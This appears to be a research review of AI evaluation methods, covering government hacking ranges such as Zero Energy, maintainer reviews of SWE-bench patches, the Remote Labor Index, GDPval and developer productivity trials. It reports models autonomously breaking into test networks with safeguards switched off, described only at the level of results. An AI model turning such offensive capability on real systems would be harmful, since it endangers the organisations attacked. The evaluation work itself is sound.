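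| Model | ExploitBench (public) | Average step reached on The Last Ones (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US models | 76% | 28.5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 of 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 11 of 32 |

*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports the 76% average for the US models, which the institutes did not name. The order is the same on both tests, and Kimi K3 is far behind on the public one as well. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the leading US models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Secrecy can't explain the gap, because it also appears on a test that anyone can run.

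This evidence has limits. UK AISI and CAISI based Kimi K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone because of how the model was hosted. They ran the US models with some safeguards switched off, so anyone who reruns ExploitBench on the ordinary versions may get refusals and lower scores. Even CAISI's own figure for GLM-5.2 rose from 21.4% in its July 8 report to 24% here.

### The UK institute's private cyber tests

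The American and British institutes first tested models together in late 2024, when they examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Those models are now obsolete, but Britain's AISI has since built a large private collection of hacking tasks, which can be used to check CAISI's estimates against a second government's hidden tests.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) uses AISI's cyber ranges and 70 tasks that each test a particular skill. The tasks range from problems for a technically minded novice to eight that need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI then matched each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their releases.

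| Model | Basis of the estimate | Similar to | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 |
| V4 Pro | CAISI, all domains | GPT-5 | about 8 |
| V4 Pro | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| V4 Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | below Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber only | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
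| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |

The two institutes agree most closely about GLM-5.2's cyber ability. CAISI used public benchmarks and AISI used private tasks, and both found the model about level with Opus 4.6. This is good evidence of convergent validity, though the institutes work together and CAISI's harness runs on AISI's Inspect software. Someone who suspects the American government of bias may not see Britain's as fully independent.

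AISI's estimates of V4's lag are all longer than DeepSeek's two months, but they cover only hacking, so they can't confirm CAISI's eight months for general ability. The match with Opus 4.5 is also approximate. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the same results place V4 between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make the lag five to eight months. With 70 tasks, a score near 50% can have a standard error of 6 points, which is enough to match a model with the wrong release.

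AISI tested whether its token limit had affected the result, but CAISI's reports on V4 and GLM-5.2 include no such test. AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, and each open model still had the same closest match. AISI considers its ranges weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because there are fewer ranges. When a model stalls partway through a range, it may lack the hacking skill for the next step or it may have lost track of a long plan. AISI also thinks its setup slightly underestimates open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

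The lag hasn't changed much since. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results on three new ranges with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

#### Comparing two leading models

Private ranges are less useful for ranking close competitors. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large more than a third of the time.

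Public benchmarks don't give a consistent ranking either. In CAISI's results, Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench (57% to 41%) but trails it on CTF-Archive-Diamond (66% to 71%). AISI notes that later versions of the same model can have noticeably different abilities, so a private result and a public score for "Mythos Preview" may come from different versions.

### Zero Energy and OpenAI's "Critical" rating

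Developers also rate how dangerous their own models are, and a hidden test can check those ratings. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". On September 3, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical.

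Three months later, AISI reported on a new private range, Zero Energy. Earlier ranges had a planted route for an attacker to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network whose design had been through a security review, with no planted route, so the model has to find its own way in. AISI built its harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

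GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI concluded in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both Astra models could break into a more secure network without human help, and described this as a rapid advance since April. The result is consistent with OpenAI's own ratings of High for Sol and Critical for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now.

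The result is relevant mainly to the second route to Critical, new attacks on well-protected targets, and is incomplete evidence even for that. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Switching off the safeguards is reasonable when testing what the model can do, but the lack of defenders and the head start made the attack easier.

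GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve attempts are also stronger evidence about Zero Energy than about networks in general. The 95% Wilson interval for its success rate, 76% to 100%, applies only to further attempts on that network. If AISI repeated the test, it would still be sampling only one network.

A range can also make progress look more sudden than it is, because a model has to complete every step to succeed. In a 20-step attack, a model that completes each step 80% of the time will finish the whole attack about 1% of the time. If it improves to 99% per step, it will finish about 82% of the time. The jump from Sol's zero to Astra's perfect record could therefore come from a much smaller improvement in the underlying skills.

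Results from the security company Irregular, another private evaluator, also show a large improvement and fit this explanation. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on realistic attack scenarios rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. A separate suite, FrontierCyber, tests models on real software and hardware, so it is closer to the first route to Critical. Success there rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, so Astra still fails most of the hard challenges. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

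ExploitBench, the public benchmark that CAISI used for Kimi K3, is no longer useful for testing models as strong as GPT-6 Astra. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws found in the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the new ones may be harder to exploit.

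For now, Zero Energy can still distinguish between leading models. AISI's December 1 report covered only OpenAI's models, and AISI said it expected to test other developers' models. A week later, it reported that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5, which is not Anthropic's most capable model, had completed AISI's hardest range.

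## Experts' judgement of work that passes automatic tests

A program can check whether an agent has broken into Zero Energy, because breaking in is the whole task. It's harder for a program to check whether a software repair is good. If the agent in the library example fixed the fines by copying the date comparison into a second file, all 42 tests would pass. But the project's maintainer, who decides which changes go into the program, would then have two copies to keep consistent and might well send the repair back.

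Researchers can find out how often this happens by keeping the task and the agent's work but replacing the automatic grader with the maintainer who would have to accept it. Both graders then judge the same patch (a proposed set of changes to the code), so a gap between their verdicts can't come from the harness, the token budget or the choice of tasks. Contamination is also an unlikely cause, because a model that reproduced the original fix from memory would probably satisfy the maintainer as well as the tests, which should shrink the gap.

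### Maintainers review SWE-bench Verified

In March 2026, METR published a study that applied this design to SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the 500 tasks.

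The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each one. They may sometimes have guessed, since AI-written code has recognizable patterns. They couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient toward the models.

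METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any patch that failed the benchmark's tests. It checked 31 such patches and found good work on only one of 27 tasks. But METR didn't pick those patches at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%, so faulty tests could account for a little of the gap.

#### Adjusting for the human baseline

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches, the original fixes that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. On average they rated the human patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejected ones were probably close enough that another reviewer might have accepted them.

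METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%, meaning that they accept its work half as often as a human's. METR reports the average gap between tests and maintainers as 34.9 points before this adjustment and 24.2 points after it, with a standard error of 2.7. Those two gaps are enough to work out the average rates:

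| Average of five models | Unadjusted | Divided by the human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| Accepted by maintainers | 22.8% | 33.5% |
| Gap in points | 34.9 | 24.2 |

The first row doesn't change because every human patch passes the tests. The maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human patches.

There is clearly a gap, but its adjusted size is less certain than the standard error suggests, because METR treats the 68% baseline as exact. The baseline comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from 54% to 80%, which corresponds to a gap of about 15 to 29 points. If some maintainers recognized fixes that their own projects had merged, the baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

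It also varied between projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the Sphinx patches and another all the pytest ones, so pytest may have stricter standards or just a stricter reviewer.

#### Why maintainers rejected patches

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches fixed the problem but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code, and some didn't fix the reported problem, even though they passed the tests. Better tests could in principle catch the last two kinds of failure, but it's much harder to test whether code is easy to maintain.

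Maintainers' reasons for rejecting work changed from model to model. They accepted barely more of Claude Opus 4's work than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus 4's attempts passed the tests and failed only on code quality. The improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

This might suggest that maintainers' verdicts improve more slowly than test scores. METR found that the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so this is weak evidence. When METR counted only models that had led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a slower rise.

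#### Whether the order of models changed

METR also calculated time horizons from both sets of verdicts, using the benchmark's own estimates of how long each fix should take:

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
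| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Sonnet 4.5 came first either way, but GPT-5 fell from second place to joint last. METR warns that these horizons are unstable because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length. The swap between Opus 4 and 3.7 Sonnet is probably not meaningful.

GPT-5's fall is more convincing because the acceptance rates support it. The average gap was 24.2 points for all five models and 20.6 for the four Claude models, which implies a gap of about 39 points for GPT-5. If every model's gap has a similar error, GPT-5's is more than two standard errors larger than the Claude average. METR also describes GPT-5 as substantially weaker on code quality. A company choosing between GPT-5 and Opus 4 by their tied test results would therefore have missed a clear difference in the maintainers' verdicts.

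METR doesn't claim to have found a fixed limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study, Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old, so the gap for current models could be quite different.

### Harder tasks and METR's own software

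METR (2025) had tried a smaller version of this comparison in August 2025. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real issues from stdlib-js and Hypothesis, two large open-source projects that had taken part in METR's trial of developers' productivity. Maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue. The human fixes averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench Verified sample. The model passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's researchers then reviewed 15 patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

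The reviewers accepted none of the 15 patches, but 11 of those had also failed the tests. Zero acceptances among the four that passed is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 49%. The reviewers also weren't maintainers of the projects and knew that a model had written the patches. They could look at the original human fixes but didn't grade them, so there is no human acceptance rate to compare with the model's.

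All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, a fault that the maintainers in the later study were told to overlook. Overlooking it here wouldn't have changed the verdict, because every patch had at least two other kinds of fault, such as missing documentation or bad formatting.

METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to make a patch that passes the tests mergeable, while the original developers took 1.3 hours on average to write their fixes from scratch. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that a patch that fails review can still contain most of the work.

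In its research on time horizons, METR also checked them against real work by testing agents on a small set of issues from its internal software, which models could not have trained on. The time horizons, measured on METR's mostly hidden suite, predicted the agents' performance reasonably well when task length was based on the time taken by contractors, who were unfamiliar with the code. They overestimated it when task length was based on the much shorter time METR's maintainers took.

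The stdlib-js and Hypothesis results don't fit this pattern neatly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a time horizon of about an hour, so on METR's usual curve it should solve about 44% of 1.3-hour tasks. It scored 38%, which is close to that, even though the 1.3 hours was maintainers' time. Both projects are well documented and hold their discussions in public, which may leave a newcomer with less to learn. Both samples are also small enough for chance to explain the difference.

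### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, combines private tasks with human grading. It has 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio, and only ten are public. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours.

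Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as meeting the brief at least as well. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, though high agreement is easier to reach when nearly all the work is bad.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these later results:

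| Model | Success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 1.6 |

The standard errors are calculated from the number of projects. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) gives a slightly different early figure for Fable 5, 16.1%. Fable 5's lead is probably real, but Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by only five projects, which could easily be luck.

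Some of the rise since October came from better harnesses. The original agents had a budget of $30 per project. The newer ones had $50, or $150 for Fable 5. They also had a second agent that criticized drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out.

The leaderboard scores also seem to include the ten public projects. Scale Labs says it uses only the 230 private projects, but a score of 8.33% matches 20 projects out of 240 and no whole number out of 230. Nearly all the other scores also match whole numbers out of 240.

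#### An AI judge that was too lenient

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the agent's work. It calibrated the judge on four earlier models, whose combined success rate was 3.3%, then tried it on two new ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. It accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while people accepted 8.33%.

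In one project, for example, the client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 produced a good-looking picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was a set of crude, untextured shapes. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look around, which is the kind of work agents are still bad at.

The judge still ranked the models well, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.90, but that figure covers few models and depends heavily on the gap between the two new ones and the rest. A custodian who calibrates an AI grader on last year's models can't assume it will stay accurate on this year's, because newer models may be better at producing work that only looks finished.

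### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval covers more ordinary office work, such as producing documents, spreadsheets and slides. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take an experienced professional seven hours on average. An expert in the occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beats or ties with the human's. A model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%, because ties count in its favor.

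Most of GDPval's tasks are private, but its published results come from 220 tasks whose instructions and files OpenAI has released. As with any public benchmark, there is a risk that developers train on these tasks.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, with 47.6%. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, GPT-5.4 83.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). The announcement doesn't state whether experts or an automated grader made these comparisons.

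OpenAI also trained an AI grader, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Although the gap is only five points, the grader's average scores could still be wrong. If most of its mistakes favor the models, every score will be too high. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts for grading.

#### Why GPT-5.5 scores 85% on one and 6% on the other

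GPT-5.5 matches or beats professionals on 84.9% of GDPval comparisons and 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects. A reader who saw only one of these scores could badly misjudge what GPT-5.5 can do.

Much of the difference must come from the tasks. GDPval's tasks include all the context the model needs, and most of them require office documents. The Remote Labor Index includes 3D models, video and music, and its average project took a professional about 29 hours. Length alone doesn't explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, because agents did no worse on the projects that took people longest. Time horizons don't work on this benchmark for the same reason.

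The two benchmarks may agree better on the order of models. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported Elo ratings, which come from comparing models, on GDPval-AA v2, an adaptation of GDPval. Fable 5 scored 1,760, Opus 4.8 scored 1,600 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494, the same order as on the Remote Labor Index. With only three models, the match could easily be luck.

A newer model isn't always better at this kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), which made the adaptation, found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so by the usual formula Sol's work should win about 56% of their comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task to Sol's 45, so it may have stopped too early.

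### Automatic graders in hidden suites

Many hidden suites, including PortBench and the commercial part of SWE-bench Pro, rely on automatic grading. Hiding the tasks guards against contamination, but the grader may still accept unusable work. For example, a port could pass every PortBench case with code so tangled that no programmer would want to maintain it.

Comparing a hidden benchmark with a public one won't expose this problem if both rely on tests, because an agent that writes working but unmaintainable code will do well on both.

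Outsiders can't simply use METR's average result to adjust a hidden score. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 58% of the test score, which would turn a hidden score of 60% into 35%. But the gap between the test score and the acceptance rate was more than twice as large for pytest as for scikit-learn, and nearly twice as large for GPT-5 as for the Claude models, so a custodian has to measure it on its own tasks.

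This can be a small project. Suppose an agent passes 24 of 40 hidden tasks. The custodian could mix those 24 solutions with 24 human ones, remove any labels, and give them to people who do such work for a living. If each review takes an hour, about as long as GDPval's comparisons, reviewing all 48 takes 48 hours of expert time. If the reviewers accept 12 of the agent's solutions, the 95% interval for its acceptance rate runs from 31% to 69%. That range is wide, but it would rule out nearly all of the agent's passing solutions being usable. The custodian could publish the acceptance rates for the agent and human solutions without revealing any of the tasks.

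Whether a custodian should do this depends on what the score is for. A company that wants agents to maintain its software needs code that its own programmers would accept. But a government worried about cyberattacks can ignore code quality, because an exploit that works is dangerous however badly the agent wrote it.

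## Field trials, surveys and usage records of developers

A maintainer who accepts an agent's patch may have lost time describing the task, waiting for the agent and checking the result. To find out whether AI saves developers time, researchers let them use it for some work and not for other work, then compare their speed or output. The change AI causes is called uplift. Uplift is the obvious real-world outcome to check a suite's scores against if the suite is meant to show how useful a model is to programmers. But most trials have compared one set of tools with no tools, so they provide little evidence about which models are better.

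### METR's trial in early 2025

METR ran the best-known trial from February to June 2025, with 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

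Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When allowed AI, developers could use any tool, but mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. They recorded their own times, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested.

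Because the developers defined each task before the coin toss, AI couldn't make them look more productive by splitting one job into several or by producing longer code. Trials that count lines of code or completed tasks don't have this protection.

The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts a cut of 38%.

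The exact figure depends on a statistical adjustment. Before the adjustment, tasks done with AI took 34% longer on average, but that group happened to contain slightly harder tasks. Becker and colleagues found similar slowdowns when they estimated the effect in other ways.

The researchers also labelled what developers were doing in 84 hours of usable screen recordings. When using AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

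### Three explanations for the gap with benchmarks

Leading models were solving 70% to 75% of SWE-bench Verified by August 2025, so a slowdown was surprising. METR considers three ways to reconcile the slowdown with the benchmark scores.

METR's trial may have underestimated how much AI helps developers, because they may have used it too much as a result of being in an experiment, or used it badly. METR can't rule this out entirely, but the slowdown was similar for developers who reported overusing AI and those who didn't, and for those with and without experience of Cursor.

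Benchmarks may overestimate what AI can do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone on issues from two of the trial's projects, and none of the patches METR reviewed was ready to merge, even those that passed the tests. METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggests that automatic grading helps explain the gap between the model's one-hour time horizon and the slowdown in the trial.

Both results may also be correct, but for different kinds of work. Benchmark tasks usually come with all the necessary information, whereas the trial's developers relied on years of unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

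The second and third explanations have better support, and both can be true, because a model can pass tests that ignore code quality and also be compared with an unusually fast human. On METR's own software, maintainers were many times faster than contractors, so an agent that matched a contractor could easily be no help to a maintainer.

### The follow-up trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. METR (2026) gives these results:

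| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The difference between +19% and −18% is slightly more than two standard errors if the two estimates are independent, so it is probably not just chance. But both newer intervals include zero, and the ten developers who returned may not be typical of the original 16.

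METR considers the newer figures unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more of them. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

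Holding back tasks like this can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts three of them to half an hour each and makes no difference to the rest, so it reduces the total by 22.5%, from 20 hours to 15.5. If she keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no benefit.

Timing was also a problem, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Others produced work of different quality with and without AI. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks assigned to the group without AI.

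METR thinks that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers, and that AI sped developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. It calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of that increase. The selection problem will probably get worse as AI improves, because more developers will refuse to work without it. A series of such trials could therefore show much slower progress than benchmarks do, even if the benchmarks were right.

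### Trials and records from companies

Earlier experiments mostly found that AI helped. Becker and colleagues cite two in which it sped up developers on artificial coding tasks by 56% and 21%. The 56% speedup was for writing a very basic web server, a task that probably resembles a lot of the model's training data.

In the largest company trial, some of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm received an AI coding assistant. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the average gain was 26%, but it was concentrated among junior developers, and senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing. These results fit METR's first trial fairly well. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that the weekly number of pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review) rose by between 12.9% and 21.8% at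 Microsoft and between 7.5% and 8.7% at Accenture.

These trials used older assistants. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examines Microsoft's introduction of two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, in early 2026. It estimates that engineers who adopted an agent merged 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The increase lasted throughout the four months studied.

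These engineers chose for themselves whether to use an agent, so Murphy-Hill and colleagues used the records of engineers who never used either tool to estimate what the agent users would have done without one. When they applied the method as if the agents had arrived in October 2025, it found a reassuringly small change of −1.1%. But this test can't rule out that some engineers took up an agent just as they were starting work that would have produced many pull requests anyway. The engineers also already had older AI tools, so the 24% is the gain from adding an agent to those tools.

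A merged pull request is an imperfect unit of output as well. If agents encourage engineers to submit smaller changes, the count rises without more work getting done. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants, of which a typical study used five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple, universal answer. According to Murphy-Hill and colleagues, even among field experiments that assign AI at random, some found no significant change in merged pull requests and others found a significant increase.

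### Working alone and assisting a person

Agent benchmarks usually measure what a model can do alone. How much it helps a person also depends on how fast that person would be without it and how long they take to check its work.

Let T be the time a task takes by hand, c the time a developer spends prompting the AI and checking its work, and p the probability that the work is usable. If she does the task by hand whenever the AI fails, then

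expected time with AI = c + (1 − p)T.

AI saves time only if p is greater than c/T.

Suppose the library's maintainer could fix the fines by hand in 30 minutes, or spend 20 minutes prompting a model and checking its work. A new volunteer would need two hours by hand, or 40 minutes to prompt and check. The table shows what happens if the model improves.

| Chance that the AI's work is usable | Maintainer (30 minutes by hand) | New volunteer (120 minutes by hand) |
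|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32 minutes (7% longer) | 88 minutes (27% shorter) |
| 80% | 26 minutes (13% shorter) | 64 minutes (47% shorter) |

A model that solves 60% of such tasks on a benchmark can therefore slow down an expert and speed up a beginner, and neither result would show that the benchmark was wrong. The calculation is simplified because it leaves out that a failed attempt can still contain useful code, and that a developer can do other work while the agent runs, which reduces c. She could also avoid using AI on tasks where it won't help, though the forecasts in METR's trial suggest that developers aren't very good at judging this.

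Agents that work more autonomously can also change which tasks people take on. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) describes a controlled study that compared agents with assistants that help programmers while they work. The agents completed some tasks that people might not have managed alone, but users had trouble understanding what the agents had done.

### What it takes to confirm a ranking

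Suppose a hidden suite ranks North's model above South's, and a trial finds that developers work 15% faster with North's model than with no AI. The trial confirms that North's model is useful but doesn't test the ranking, since developers might have worked 25% faster with South's. A trial of one generation of tools provides only one data point, which cannot show whether higher scores go with larger speedups.

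Combining METR's two trials doesn't solve this. Their results differ in the direction benchmarks would predict, but the tools, developers, tasks and pay all changed between the trials.

In Microsoft's records, engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI than in weeks when they didn't, and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. These figures don't rank the underlying models, because the two products are different harnesses, Microsoft gave Claude Code mainly to particular divisions and individuals, and the engineers chose when to use each product. Microsoft also owns the maker of Copilot CLI, and the researchers say that their position may have influenced their work.

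The fairest test is to randomly assign different models to similar people doing similar work, but it is expensive. If METR's first trial had compared two models, with equally noisy data, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in completion time of about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 1,300 tasks. At two hours per task and $150 an hour, the developers' pay alone would be nearly $400,000.

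#### Programmers with different models

An early experiment of this kind is Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*. They had 243 people, mostly computer science students, do short coding tasks with one of several models or with none. All the models are now obsolete. The team compared the results with scores on HumanEval, a public benchmark of small programming problems. For the chat versions of the models, they found:

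| Comparison | Higher HumanEval score | Faster per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 34B over CodeLlama 7B | 19% | 22.8% | 2.8% to 38.7% |
| GPT-3.5 over CodeLlama 34B | 85% | 8.3% | −11.2% to 24.6% |

The model that scored higher on the benchmark also seemed to help people more, but not in proportion to its score. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that benchmark gains may stop being useful beyond some point. Their data can't really establish this, because the second interval is wide enough to include an improvement as large as the first. Each group had only about 25 to 35 people. They also found no significant difference between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, but they recruited the GPT-4o group later instead of assigning it at random.

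The models that people preferred weren't always the ones that helped most. Participants accepted 5% of autocomplete suggestions from CodeLlama 34B and 9% from the smaller model, but they finished tasks faster with CodeLlama 34B. The difference in acceptance could be chance, but it is a reason not to use acceptance rates as a substitute for measuring speed.

#### Better models, but not better assisted work

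In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) ran a larger experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers each had access to one of 13 models or to none. Participants finished tasks about 8% faster for each year later that their model was released. Merali's earlier *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) found in an experiment that translators worked 12.3% faster for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train their model.

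The 2025 experiment also provides some of the clearest evidence that a model's ability to work alone is different from its ability to assist a person. Expert graders marked written and analytical work out of 7. People without AI averaged 3.5. Working alone, the weakest models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 and the strongest about 5 to 6, but people using AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had. They improved the weak models' answers but made the strong models' answers worse. This lost them money, because a grade of 5 doubled their pay and the strongest models' own answers would often have earned it.

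A hidden suite could therefore rank models correctly by how well they work alone and still fail to predict the quality of assisted work, though it might predict speed better. The experiment can't test a suite's ranking directly, because it used release dates and computing power instead of suite scores, and only about 36 people used each model if the groups were equal. Participants also had only a chat window. On tasks that required several steps with other software, newer models did not save a statistically significant amount of time.

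#### Users' ratings of coding agents

Developers of a live product can assign models to users at random much more cheaply. For *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned models in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and asked users to rate its work from one to five stars. The study covered 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users, who mostly used it for their own work. Users rated Claude Sonnet 4 about 6% higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 8% higher than GPT-5.

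Users' lower ratings of GPT-5 conflict with the benchmarks, since GPT-5 had beaten Sonnet 4 on six of the seven that Chen and colleagues considered. The maintainers' verdicts on SWE-bench Verified showed a similar pattern, with GPT-5 losing more than the Claude models did. Users also pushed code to their projects 16% less often with GPT-5, which suggests that their lower ratings weren't only about how it communicated.

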